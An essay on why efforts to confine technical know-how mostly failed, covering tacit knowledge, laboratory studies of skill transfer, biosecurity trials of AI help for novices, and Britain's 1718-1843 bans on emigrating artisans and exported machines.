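# Attempts to stop the spread of technical know-how: why most failed, what slowed it, and what this suggests for AI

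## What technical know-how is and how a state can try to confine it

Technical know-how is the written and unwritten knowledge that people need to make a technology work. It includes both the recipe for an alloy and the furnaceman's sense of when the melt is ready. Governments have tried to keep it at home for at least three centuries. Between 1718 and 1843, Britain at various times forbade skilled artisans to emigrate and manufacturers to export machines. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran a joint embargo on technology for communist states. Governments now face a similar problem with artificial intelligence (AI). How well such measures can work depends partly on the kind of know-how involved, because some of it can be passed on in documents while the rest spreads only through people who have it.

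### Tacit and codified knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave modern form to the idea that people have skills they cannot fully describe. In *The Tacit Dimension*, Polanyi (1966) started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His everyday example, already used in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), is riding a bicycle. Most cyclists cannot explain how they keep their balance, and some ride perfectly well despite having a wrong explanation.

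A cyclist stays up by steering through a series of small curves, and for a given angle of lean the curvature must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Tsoukas (2002), in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, quotes this rule and explains why it doesn't help a learner. Nobody can ride while attending to a formula, and the formula leaves out many other things the rider's body responds to. Instruction helps up to a point, but as Polanyi put it, a pupil who succeeds has discovered something that the teacher was unable to tell him.

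Tacit knowledge is skill that people use but have not put, or cannot put, fully into words, drawings or code. Codified knowledge is written down well enough for others to copy it and use it without its author. The two nearly always work together. Tsoukas points out that even a good map is useless to a person who cannot match it to the streets around them. The same is true of a blueprint, though documents vary in how much skill they require of the reader.

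An industrial example is the first fully automatic bread-making machine for the home, which the Japanese firm Matsushita launched in 1987. An early prototype made poor bread, so Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the project, apprenticed herself to the head baker of the Osaka International Hotel to learn how he kneaded. At first her loaves were quite different from his, although they used the same ingredients, and neither could say why. Her colleagues understood little of what she had learned until the engineers went to the hotel and kneaded dough themselves. Tanaka eventually described the movement as a "twisting stretch" and told the engineers when the machine's propeller should turn faster or more strongly. They added ribs inside the case to hold the dough back as it turned. After a year of trial and error, the machine made bread of the quality she wanted.

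Scholars disagree about what happened there. The management theorists Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi, who made the story famous, say the team converted the baker's tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. Tsoukas replies that Tanaka acquired a skill that shows only in her work, and that no set of rules is equivalent to it. Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested the claim by baking with and without a breadmaker. They concluded that the machine mimics the mechanical side of only a few of the baker's actions, and its users supply the rest.

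Their account seems the better one, and it implies that keeping a skill secret will not always stop a rival, who may find another way to get a good enough result. A foreign firm that bought the machine and copied the ribs would be no closer to kneading like the baker, but it could sell bread machines.

### Unwritten knowledge and knowledge that resists writing

People often call any unwritten knowledge "tacit", whether or not it could be written down. *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) sets out to separate these two cases. As Kimble explains in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, their scheme distinguishes knowledge that is already written down, knowledge that could be, and knowledge that nobody can articulate. Whether anyone writes down the second kind depends on the expected costs and benefits. The costs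 include agreeing on a vocabulary and keeping the text up to date, and one strategic risk is that competitors can imitate whatever a firm makes explicit. Cowan and colleagues also describe a group that knows its manual so well that nobody opens it any more, so a visitor sees only skill even though the manual still exists.

Some know-how is unwritten but could easily be written down, as Iran's uranium centrifuges show. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) reports that Iranian engineers had ample information on how to build the machines, yet a significant number went out of balance and disintegrated. The technicians had been assembling the parts with bare hands, and a trace of sweat is enough to unbalance a rotor that spins at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute. The programme lost a number of centrifuges, and probably some weeks, finding this out. The missing instruction, to wear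 fabric gloves, could have leaked in a letter.

Between the gloves and the bicycle lie several intermediate cases. The sociologist Harry Collins sorted them in a study of why some scientists can perform an experiment that others cannot. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, distinguished five kinds of knowledge that pass through personal contact:

- Concealed knowledge: tricks of the trade that a scientist withholds, or that a journal has no room for.
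- Mismatched salience: the two sides attend to different variables, so one does not think to mention what the other does not think to ask.
- Ostensive knowledge: things that a person can show or point to but cannot convey in words or pictures.
- Unrecognised knowledge: habits that matter although neither teacher nor pupil realises it. Stradivari's apprentices picked up his varnish in this way, and its importance came to light only centuries later.
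- Uncognizable knowledge: abilities such as forming proper sentences in one's native language, which people acquire by long imitation without knowing how they do it.

People can write down concealed tricks and knowledge hidden by mismatched salience as soon as somebody asks the right question, and unrecognised habits once science explains them. Whether anyone can ever write down the last category is disputed, and Polanyi himself was not clear about it. *Tacit Knowledge*, a background note from the London School of Economics, finds two readings of his claim that the rules of a skill are "unspecifiable". The weaker is that people can follow the rules without stating them, and the stronger is that nobody could ever state them. A government trying to protect a ten-year lead can leave that question open, since on either reading a skill that nobody has yet specified spreads slowly, from person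 to person.

A state cannot assume that a tacit skill will stay tacit, though. Steinmueller, in *Economics of knowledge codification*, observes that techniques for codifying knowledge improve, which shifts the boundary between what is tacit and what can be codified. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA, shows how far that boundary can shift. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, recalls that in the early days a laboratory typically had one technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work. Laboratories now buy a machine and train their staff to run it. A rule that stopped technicians from travelling would have slowed the spread of PCR in its first years but would do very little today.

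### Channels and the restrictions aimed at them

Know-how leaves a country by four main channels, and states have a characteristic restriction for each.

| Channel | What passes through it | Typical restriction |
|---|---|---|
| People | Tacit skill, plus whatever they remember of the documents | Exit bans; limits on whom they may work for or teach |
| Machines | Skill that engineers have built into equipment | Export bans |
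| Documents | Codified knowledge: drawings, formulae, manuals, code | Secrecy; prosecution of spies |
| Finished products | Whatever a buyer can work out by using the product or taking it apart | Limits on sale |

People carry more know-how than any other channel. Methods of making cement, firing porcelain and cutting stone spread widely in early modern Europe among workers who could neither read nor do sums, as the LSE note points out. Literate professions also depend on people moving. In the 1930s Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, its particle accelerator, but according to Dennis, builders elsewhere often failed unless they had one of Lawrence's students with them.

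A state that tries to control the movement of people with know-how has to watch both the experts who leave and the foreigners who come to learn. After 1991 the United States paid for programmes to keep former Soviet weapons scientists from selling their skills abroad. Carrigan argues that the feared exodus to hostile states never happened, but that few people monitored who was entering Russia to learn. By 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites. American law now covers some of this learning by visitors through the "deemed export" rule, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export.

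Documents raise a different difficulty, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. Present-day export controls require a government licence before listed goods, data or services go to foreigners. They cover both "technical data", such as blueprints and manuals, and "technical assistance", such as training and working knowledge, which correspond roughly to codified and tacit knowledge. Montiel (2025) notes in *Intangible Threats*, an opinion piece on missile technology, that transfers of such knowledge are very hard to track and need to happen only once. That is truer of a blueprint than of a skill, which may take months of contact to pass on.

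Finished products are the channel a seller has the most reason to keep open, since selling them is usually the point of having the technology. An AI company that sells access to a model also sells the text the model writes, and a competitor can train its own model on that text (a practice known as distillation).

The channels partly substitute for one another. An exit ban on workers achieves little if the rival can buy a machine that does the job, as does a ban on machine exports if the rival can hire the person who designs them. The effect of any restriction therefore depends on whether it closes the channel through which the rival would have obtained what it lacked.

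### The receiver's side

How much a rival can do with a stolen drawing or a hired foreman depends on what it already knows. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) introduced the term "absorptive capacity" for a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. The term can also be applied to countries, to describe their ability to understand, use and improve what they obtain from outside.

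A firm's capacity to absorb outside knowledge rests mostly on prior related knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal cite a study in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Firms build this capacity by doing their own research, manufacturing, and sending staff for advanced training. One well-informed employee is not enough, because colleagues need the background to understand what that person brings in. The capacity is also cumulative, so a firm that neglects a field early may be unable to enter it later.

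A rival's absorptive capacity, its ability to understand and use outside knowledge, makes it harder to judge whether a restriction worked. A backward rival that fails to copy a technology might have failed without the ban. A restriction that drives a capable rival to do its own research may also make that rival better at absorbing the next technology it obtains.

### Three ways to fail, and how to measure delay

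When historians or officials say that a restriction failed, they may mean that the rival eventually got the technology, that the rival got it no later than it would have without the restriction, or that the restriction did more harm than good to the state that imposed it.

Prevention is a very demanding standard. Dennis, writing about nuclear weapons in the CIA's journal, judges that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a determined programme. It makes early failures more frequent, raises costs and lengthens the work. He calls it a "show slower" and sees the value of the extra time in what diplomacy and economic pressure can do with it. On that view the quantity to look for is the counterfactual delay, D:

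D = T(with restriction) − T(without restriction)

Here T is the date when the rival can first do a specific thing. Which thing we choose matters because a rival may produce a single example years before it can manufacture at a competitive price, and a restriction may delay one but not the other.

Suppose that in 1900 country A, the only maker of a certain optical glass, forbids its glassmakers to emigrate and its firms to export furnaces, and country B makes its first saleable glass in 1912. The ban has failed to prevent B from making the glass. But if B would otherwise have hired two foremen from A and made it by 1904, the ban succeeded as a delaying measure, with D = 1912 − 1904 = 8 years. If B had no chemists and would have needed until 1912 anyway, D is zero, although every recorded event is the same. D can also be negative: if B would have kept buying A's glass until 1915, and financed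 research only because of the ban, D is −3 years.

The ban pays if A earns more from the delay than it loses in furnace sales. Suppose A gives up 1 million crowns a year in sales from 1900 to 1912, or 12 million in all. If its monopoly on the glass is worth 2 million a year, the eight extra years bring in 16 million and the ban pays. At 1 million a year, they bring in 8 million and it does not. A loses sales for as long as the ban is in force but gains only from the years of delay.

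Once A imposes a ban, nobody can observe T(without restriction), so analysts have to estimate it from something else, such as a similar technology that no ban covered, a similar country outside the ban's reach, or the pace of copying after the ban ended. None of these is an exact substitute. States tend to restrict the technologies that rivals want most. These would have spread fast without a ban, so comparing them with unrestricted technologies may make the ban look less effective than it was. If the restricted technologies were also the hardest to copy, the comparison makes the ban look more effective than it was. Analysts also have to judge the rival's skill, and outsiders can get this badly wrong. Dennis suggests that before the 1991 Gulf War intelligence agencies expected Iraq to start from the point other nuclear states had reached, when it was in fact enriching uranium with a type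 of device from the 1940s.

### Kinds of evidence

Each kind of evidence on these restrictions has a typical blind spot. Laboratory and interview studies follow a skill closely from one person to another, but they cover few cases and mostly willing teachers. Customs records cover the smugglers whom officers caught, and parliamentary records contain testimony from manufacturers with money at stake. The officials who assess an embargo may have a stake in it. Comparisons of weapons programmes rely on a handful of countries, and secret-police files are better at showing what spies delivered than what factories managed to use. Statistical studies depend on things that can be counted, such as patents and job changes. Court cases cover only the disputes that somebody chose to bring, and tests of AI models measure performance on chosen tasks at one date. Successful secrets also leave fewer records.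 A technique that never got out produces no trial, foreign patent or memoir, so a count of known cases will tend to make restrictions look less effective than they were. Undetected thefts bias the count in the opposite direction, and the size of either bias is hard to establish.

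## Laboratory and interview studies of how skills are passed on

The claim that skill travels with people rests largely on fieldwork in which sociologists asked scientists how they had learned to do difficult experiments. The best-known of these studies is about a laser.

### The TEA laser

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser, which it had kept secret since getting it to work in 1968. Physicists wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power, but at high pressure the current tends to jump through the gas as an arc instead of spreading evenly. Nobody else had run one above about half an atmosphere. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

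Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the technique for building the TEA laser reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and he interviewed their members in depth. Later he interviewed staff at the five North American laboratories involved in the transfer. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Each laboratory that succeeded had learned from another that already had a working laser. Two attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device failed.

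The teachers often didn't know which details mattered. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A British laboratory found the shapes impossible to make. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins puts the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000. He also told Physics Today that people who had visited a working laser built a metal frame to hold a heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. People with only the circuit diagram naturally stood the capacitor on the bench, which made the connecting lead too long for the laser to work.

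The study doesn't show that the skill was impossible to write down, since somebody who knew that the lead's length mattered could have written "keep this lead short" in a single line. Some of the gaps were also deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove that its authors have done the work and never enough for others to repeat it. Several hosts were more politely secretive with visitors, answering every question but volunteering nothing. A fuller article later gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American group that set out to follow it began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances.

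Collins mapped twelve transfers of laser-building know-how between laboratories. Only four involved a long stay by a visiting fellow, student or temporary worker. The other eight happened through visits and telephone calls. A ban on emigration would therefore have left those eight routes open, at least among scientists who could already build other lasers and needed only the missing details.

The sample is small, and Collins says he chose a field unusually well suited to his argument, because it was new and experimental. He found the laboratories by asking each one to name others. This method could miss a group that had worked alone from the journals, and such a group would be evidence against his argument. To check for such groups, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, searched grant applications and searched citations. These checks found three, four and one,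 respectively, of the seven laboratories he already knew about, and no others. If a solitary group was as likely to be found as the known ones, and the three checks were independent, the chance that all three missed it was about one in five (4/7 × 3/7 × 6/7). Groups that tried and gave up would be harder to find. He heard of one, outside his sample, that had built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser but abandoned it after failing to make it run.

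The study shows limits to what secrecy or a lack of contact could achieve. The British defence laboratory and a French one had enough skill of their own to come within six months of the Canadians in building a more advanced version of the laser. A British laboratory whose construction programme had failed bought a laser from a Canadian firm.

### Measuring sapphire

Collins's study of sapphire dealt with a longer delay. A material's quality factor, or Q, measures how long it rings after being struck. Physicists planning gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q, and for about 20 years a team at Moscow State University had reported values for sapphire of up to 400 million. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Western Australia tried to match this, but none got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999.

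The Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Scots tried 20 ways of suspending it over three weeks without measuring a Q above 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. He returned in 1999 with another piece, and in June, after working together for about 90 hours in a week, they measured a Q above 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

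The measurement requires hanging the crystal in a loop of thread so that almost none of its vibration leaks away. Checkhov used fine silk where the Scots had used piano wire, and hung the crystal on a much shorter thread. He did his trial runs in a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time. He greased the thread by drawing it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, a method that worked for only some of the Glasgow physicists because it depended on their skin. Above all, he was willing to spend days making tiny changes to the set-up before he believed a low reading.

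Part of this was already in print. A book by the Moscow team, available in English since 1985, recommends a fatty film ("e.g., pork fat") where the thread meets the crystal, and includes a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread. Collins remarks that a reader could easily take the drawing for a schematic. The book also could not convey how much grease was enough or how long to persist before giving up.

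Collins claims only that tacit knowledge explains at least some of the 20-year delay. There were other causes: Western scientists had few ties with Russian laboratories, and some doubted the results, while others suspected that Moscow had special crystals grown for military use. Contact with the Russian scientists built confidence as much as it taught technique. After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow group believed the Russian figures, although they had not yet seen a high reading, and this belief kept them going through months of failure.

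In July 1999, however, a month after the success in Glasgow, an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently replicated the Russian result, using a support of tungsten wire. If that is right, a competent group without Checkhov reached the same point at almost the same time, and working without him would have delayed Glasgow by about a month. One short report is weak evidence, and the Australians had the Russian publications and knew what value to aim for. But it suggests that personal contact was the surest route for Glasgow, though not the only one.

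### From golden hands to a machine

The evidence from the early cyclotrons is similar but less detailed. Builders elsewhere struggled to copy them without one of Lawrence's students from Berkeley. Dennis cites Merle Tuve, one of the outstanding experimental nuclear physicists of the 1930s, who brought in a Berkeley graduate when he decided to build a cyclotron at the Carnegie Institution in Washington. This shows that Tuve thought he needed such help, but not whether he would have failed without it or how much longer he would have taken.

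A difficult technique can become routine without anyone writing the skill down. Collins describes unwritten skills that spread until most people in the field have them, and techniques that someone builds into a machine that a buyer can switch on and use. PCR once took a gifted technician, and laboratories now buy a machine for it. Particle accelerators are now sold to industry too.

The machine matters most for a state that wants to keep a technique at home, because tacit skill becomes a weaker barrier as tools replace it. Whoever finds it profitable to build those tools sets the pace. Written and electronic communication can also weaken the barrier. Revill and Jefferson, who study biological weapons policy, argue that information and communications technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge.

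A laboratory that buys a PCR machine, like someone who buys a bread machine, gets the result without the skill. It still depends on a supplier for parts and repairs, so the purchase is only a first step for a rival that wants its own industry.

### Staff and organisation in biological weapons programmes

Laser builders worked mostly in the open and could telephone one another. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, studied biological weapons programmes, whose scientists could not. For *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), she drew on interviews with scientists from the former Soviet and American programmes and compared these programmes with smaller ones, including that of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. She argues that developing biological weapons has been slow and expensive and has rarely met sponsors' expectations, however much they spent. Because living organisms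 behave unpredictably, programmes depend heavily on experienced staff, and she considers a shortage of them the greatest barrier.

On her account, hiring them is not enough, because whether their knowledge becomes usable depends on how managers organise the work, whether teams stay together, and the political and economic conditions around them. Secrecy is especially damaging because a programme that hides from outsiders also tends to compartmentalise its own staff, who then cannot correct each other's mistakes. When a team breaks up, much of its competence is lost even though its documents survive. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi had made a similar argument about nuclear weapons designers.

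The evidence has obvious weaknesses. There have been few programmes, and retired scientists have some reason to stress how much depended on people like themselves. The comparison would miss a small programme that succeeded and was never exposed. The failures also had several causes, and a badly managed project might have failed even at something easy. Still, her finding about organisation suggests that outside pressure that forces a programme to move, hide or scatter its staff may delay it, even if no document or machine is stopped at the border.

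### Trials of advice from AI models

Unlike most documents, an AI model can answer follow-up questions and suggest from a photograph why an experiment failed, which is part of what a good teacher does. If missing details were the main obstacle for the laser builders, such a model might have supplied them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory of whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, help novices do biology. Earlier trials had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks. The organisation Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and LLMs. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025,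 participants spent four hours a day in the laboratory attempting, without human help, standard tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from. The main outcome was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
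| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) expected AI to more than double the completion rate, but it made no detectable difference. METR (2026) reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. METR evaluates AI models, and one of its researchers helped to run the trial.

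With only nine successes in all, though, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical one by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a small harm) to 2.6 (a sizeable benefit).

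Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model, which fits Collins's point that some things have to be shown. The results for growing cells fit that point less well. People traditionally learn sterile technique and how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy from a mentor, so the researchers had expected novices to struggle. But more than half of the participants who had only the internet succeeded in growing cells.

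Neither group had a human teacher, so the trial did not test whether AI can replace hands-on teaching. Collins would have predicted the low completion rates, since the participants had no contact with anyone who had done the work. But measuring how much an instructor helps would require a third group with an instructor at the bench.

A later analysis, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), re-examined the AI group's transcripts and notebooks for one of the core tasks and found that much of what had looked like missing manual skill was wrong advice. The task began with a choice that participants could make entirely at the computer. In the original coding, 56 people chose correctly but only 12 finished the task, which suggested that the difficulty was manual skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had begun their final attempt with a plan that could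 have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% on the original count. The 29 may have been the more able participants, so 41% is probably too high for the group as a whole. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and respond better to badly worded questions.

The interpretation of this result therefore depends heavily on which generation of models participants used. They had models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. According to METR, four new frontier models came out during the trial. By November 2026 OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2, and its testing had moved on to what the model can do by itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory evaluation of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow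 it can carry out. A simulation doesn't test physical handling. But if laboratories automate the handling too, the novice's manual skill will stop being the bottleneck, as the technician's did with PCR.

AI already helps beginners far more with tasks that require no hands-on work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices without it. The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

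Some biosecurity researchers think policy has always relied too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier to misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest forms of misuse require only foundational laboratory skills. The results for growing cells give this argument some support, but the results for the whole core sequence give it much less, since only nine of 153 people completed it. Those results reflect 2025 models and eight weeks of practice.

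An ability gained with a model's help can also disappear when access to the model ends, unlike a skill learned through an apprenticeship. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave some of 573 consultants access to ChatGPT and training in using it for data-science problems outside their expertise. These consultants scored higher than the control group on all three tasks, though lower than professional data scientists. Afterwards, without ChatGPT, they were no better than the control group at answering technical questions. Glasgow's physicists, by contrast, could still measure sapphire after Checkhov went home. A company that can withdraw access to its model therefore has more control over its users than a master had over a trained apprentice, unless the users can get a comparable model elsewhere.

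## British archives: the bans on emigrating artisans and exported machines, 1718 to 1843

Trained apprentices who moved abroad took their trade with them, and rulers had long tried to prevent this. China kept silk-making to itself for many centuries until, by tradition, monks carried silkworm eggs to Constantinople in the sixth century AD. Venice forbade its glassmakers to leave, but French agents lured some of them to Paris in the 1660s to make mirrors. Chinese potters had made porcelain for about a thousand years before the works at Meissen in Saxony began making it in 1710. Meissen kept the process to itself for a much shorter time. According to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, an extract from a book by the historian Barrie Trinder, it reached France in the 1730s and then England. Distance and lack of contact explain part of these delays, though nobody can say how much. The British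 bans of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries left much better records.

### The statutes

Parliament banned the export of stocking-knitting frames in 1695. It moved to restrict the emigration of artisans after John Law, a Scottish financier working for the French crown, recruited 200 to 300 Britons, including wives and apprentices, to work in France. *Artisans Abroad* (Bensimon, 2023), a history of British workers on the Continent, dates the resulting Act to 1719, though other historians give 1718. The Act covered clockmakers, watchmakers, workers in wool, iron, steel, brass and other metals, and "any other artificer of Great Britain".

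The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, later printed a summary of the penalties. A recruiter faced a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison, and a year in prison for a second offence. An ambassador or consul could order an artisan abroad to return home, and if he had not done so within six months, he forfeited his property in Britain, could no longer inherit, and lost the protection of the Crown. A magistrate could also demand security from a man preparing to leave, on the oath of one witness, and jail him if he gave none.

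Later Acts raised the penalties and added trades. Historians' dates for some of them differ by a year.

| Act | What it added |
|---|---|
| 1750 (also dated 1749) | Recruiters: £500 and a year in prison for each worker, then £1,000 and two years. Exporters of tools for wool or silk: £200 and loss of the tools |
| 1774 | Tools for cotton and linen |
| 1781 | Textile machines more generally, with their parts, models and plans |
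| 1782 | Calico printing |
| 1785 | Tools for the iron and steel trades |
| 1786 | Equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods |
| 1799 | Recruiting of coal miners |

The heaviest penalties fell on recruiters. This made sense because a recruiter had to work inside Britain, where a magistrate could reach him, while an artisan who had already left might own nothing worth forfeiting. The law also paid people to enforce it. A customs officer who seized tools received half the proceeds of their sale, and anyone who successfully sued an exporter received half the fine. An officer who knowingly let tools through forfeited £100 and lost his post.

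By the 1780s, the Acts covered people, machines, models and plans. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on exporting machines in 1843, so for 19 years a mechanic could legally take his knowledge of spinning machines abroad but could not export the machines.

### Enforcement up to 1824

The official warnings worked at first. British diplomats persuaded Law's recruits to come home, although the collapse of his finances in 1720 must have helped. The main study of the later period is the historian David Jeremy's *Damming the Flood* (1977), which draws on the papers of the Privy Council, the customs service and the Board of Trade, the government body responsible for commerce. It concludes that officials were very ingenious but that the policy became increasingly contradictory and hard to enforce.

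Letters quoted by Bensimon show that ministers knew a good deal about the smuggling of machines but could not stop it. The Board of Trade employed informers. One, known as Bill, reported in 1822 that smugglers hid machinery in assorted packages and sent it to Rye and other places on the coast, from where fishermen took it across the Channel. Consuls and private citizens also wrote in. In 1817 the consul at Calais described a large contraband trade with England. In 1821 an Englishman in Lille told the Home Secretary that somebody in Nottingham was continually sending machines to France, most recently one for making bobbin-net lace.

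Port officials had to pick out skilled artisans from among many other emigrants. About 100,000 people left Ulster alone for the United States between 1783 and 1812, and a cutler looked much like a labourer. Some artisans lied under oath. Samuel Mearbeck, who emigrated with his cutlery tools, wrote to his mother from Boston in 1817 that American customs officers had asked how he got away without swearing falsely. He replied with a line from the satirist Samuel Butler to the effect that an oath belongs to the man who imposes it, and they laughed and wrote it down. Jeremy found few such cases on record, which could mean either that perjury was rare or that it usually worked.

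Nobody has counted the prosecutions systematically, and Jeremy cites only a few. In 1798–9 the government prosecuted the French businessman Lieven Bauwens and his British associates for spying and for recruiting workers. They had told the workers they were going to Hamburg, but planned to take them to France. J. R. Harris, the leading historian of French industrial espionage, argued that the laws had some effect. French agents were afraid of arrest, and the authorities sometimes caught their relatives or the workers they had recruited. Even so, Harris found the names or traces of roughly 1,000 skilled workers and manufacturers who had left Britain and settled in France in the 90 years from 1710. That is only about 11 a year, though it excludes anyone missing from the records.

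Jeremy writes that from about 1807 the Board of Trade no longer tried to stop either artisans or machines from leaving. When unemployed arms workers in Birmingham wanted to take their tools to America in 1812, the Board suggested that another department might find them work. The Gazette printed notices in August 1800 and December 1810 acknowledging that artisans had from time to time gone abroad illegally.

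The penalties even kept some skilled people out of Britain. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, a parliamentary committee reported in 1824 that many artisans stayed abroad because they wrongly believed they could be punished for leaving. William Huskisson, the president of the Board of Trade, thought many would have come home when foreign trade was slack if they had not considered themselves outlaws.

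Customs officers also told the committee that they found it very hard to distinguish machines that were legal to export from those that were not. The Radical MP Joseph Hume, who chaired the inquiry, said in February 1825 that the French charged a 35% duty on English machines that had left England legally, but readily admitted a machine if the importer swore that it had been smuggled (Hansard doesn't record whether such machines paid any duty). In the same debate Huskisson admitted that he had let some articles out, such as hydraulic presses, although this was perhaps not strictly legal.

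### What crossed with Holker, Cockerill, Slater and Lowell

John Holker was a Lancashire man who had fought for the exiled Stuarts and escaped to France, where the head of the department of trade gave him the job of bringing Rouen's cotton industry up to English standards. From 1751 he arranged for workers to come illegally from Lancashire, and he obtained tools, minerals and finished goods for the French to study. According to Bensimon, he also introduced the two leading English spinning machines, James Hargreaves's jenny and Richard Arkwright's water frame. The French made him a noble in 1774. His recruits did not always succeed. ERIH notes that differences in raw materials and a shortage of suitable tools often prevented skilled workers from repeating abroad what they had done at home.

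William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, took mainly his own skill to the Continent. He wandered through Sweden and Russia before settling in 1798 at Verviers, in what is now Belgium but was then under French rule. His sons joined him from England, and in 1807 he opened a workshop in Liège to build machines for carding and spinning wool. He had little competition because war kept the British, who knew the most about his trade, out of the French market. By the late 1830s his son John employed more than 2,000 people in a works with its own mines and coke ovens. No customs search could have stopped Cockerill from taking his skill abroad, and once he was building machines on the Continent, his customers no longer needed to smuggle them.

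Two episodes in Philadelphia help explain why a mechanic could matter more than a machine. Joseph Hague sailed from Liverpool in May 1774 and within a year had built a spinning jenny, the first known in the city. In 1783 somebody sent a spinning mule there from England, but Hague failed to assemble this newer and more complicated machine. Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, takes the second case as proof that early in a transfer, a machine was of little use without a mechanic who understood it. Once a country had mastered a system, drawings or sample machines were enough to pass on improvements.

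Samuel Slater left for America in 1789 without drawings, relying on his memory of the Arkwright machines used in the Derbyshire mill where he had been an apprentice. He had decided to emigrate after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had paid a premium to a machine-builder. By the end of 1790, he and local craftsmen had spinning machines running in Rhode Island. In the same year, William Pollard of Philadelphia sought a patent for a water frame based on Arkwright's. As far as Jeremy could tell from a copy of the drawing, Pollard's design had two pairs of rollers for drawing out the fibres where Arkwright's had four, which would have seriously limited what it could do. But it included two later English improvements, so some of Pollard's information was up to date.

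Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, visited British mills in 1810–11 and obtained the design of the power loom. The usual account is that he memorised the design and that a gifted mechanic, Paul Moody, helped him build a working loom in Massachusetts. Jeremy ranks this among the most effective pieces of industrial espionage of the period. No clause of the Acts covered what a foreign visitor remembered, and Lowell was not a British artisan and did not need to recruit one. Many mill-owners built high walls with a gatehouse and turned strangers away, so some of the secrecy that slowed copying would have existed without the law.

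British engineers and manufacturers disagreed about what a foreigner needed to copy a machine. In the inquiries of 1824 and 1825, London engineers led by Henry Maudslay testified that the French could copy the latest textile machines from drawings in encyclopaedias. Manufacturers from Manchester, Glasgow and Norfolk replied that a copyist needed a full-size machine, not just a model. William Fairbairn of Manchester said that the French already had English machines but "have failed in setting them to work". Jeremy suspects that both sides were generalising from their own workshops. Maudslay had pioneered precision tools for cutting metal, which made copying easier for anyone who had them, and he probably overestimated rivals who did not. Manchester workshops still did more of the work by hand.

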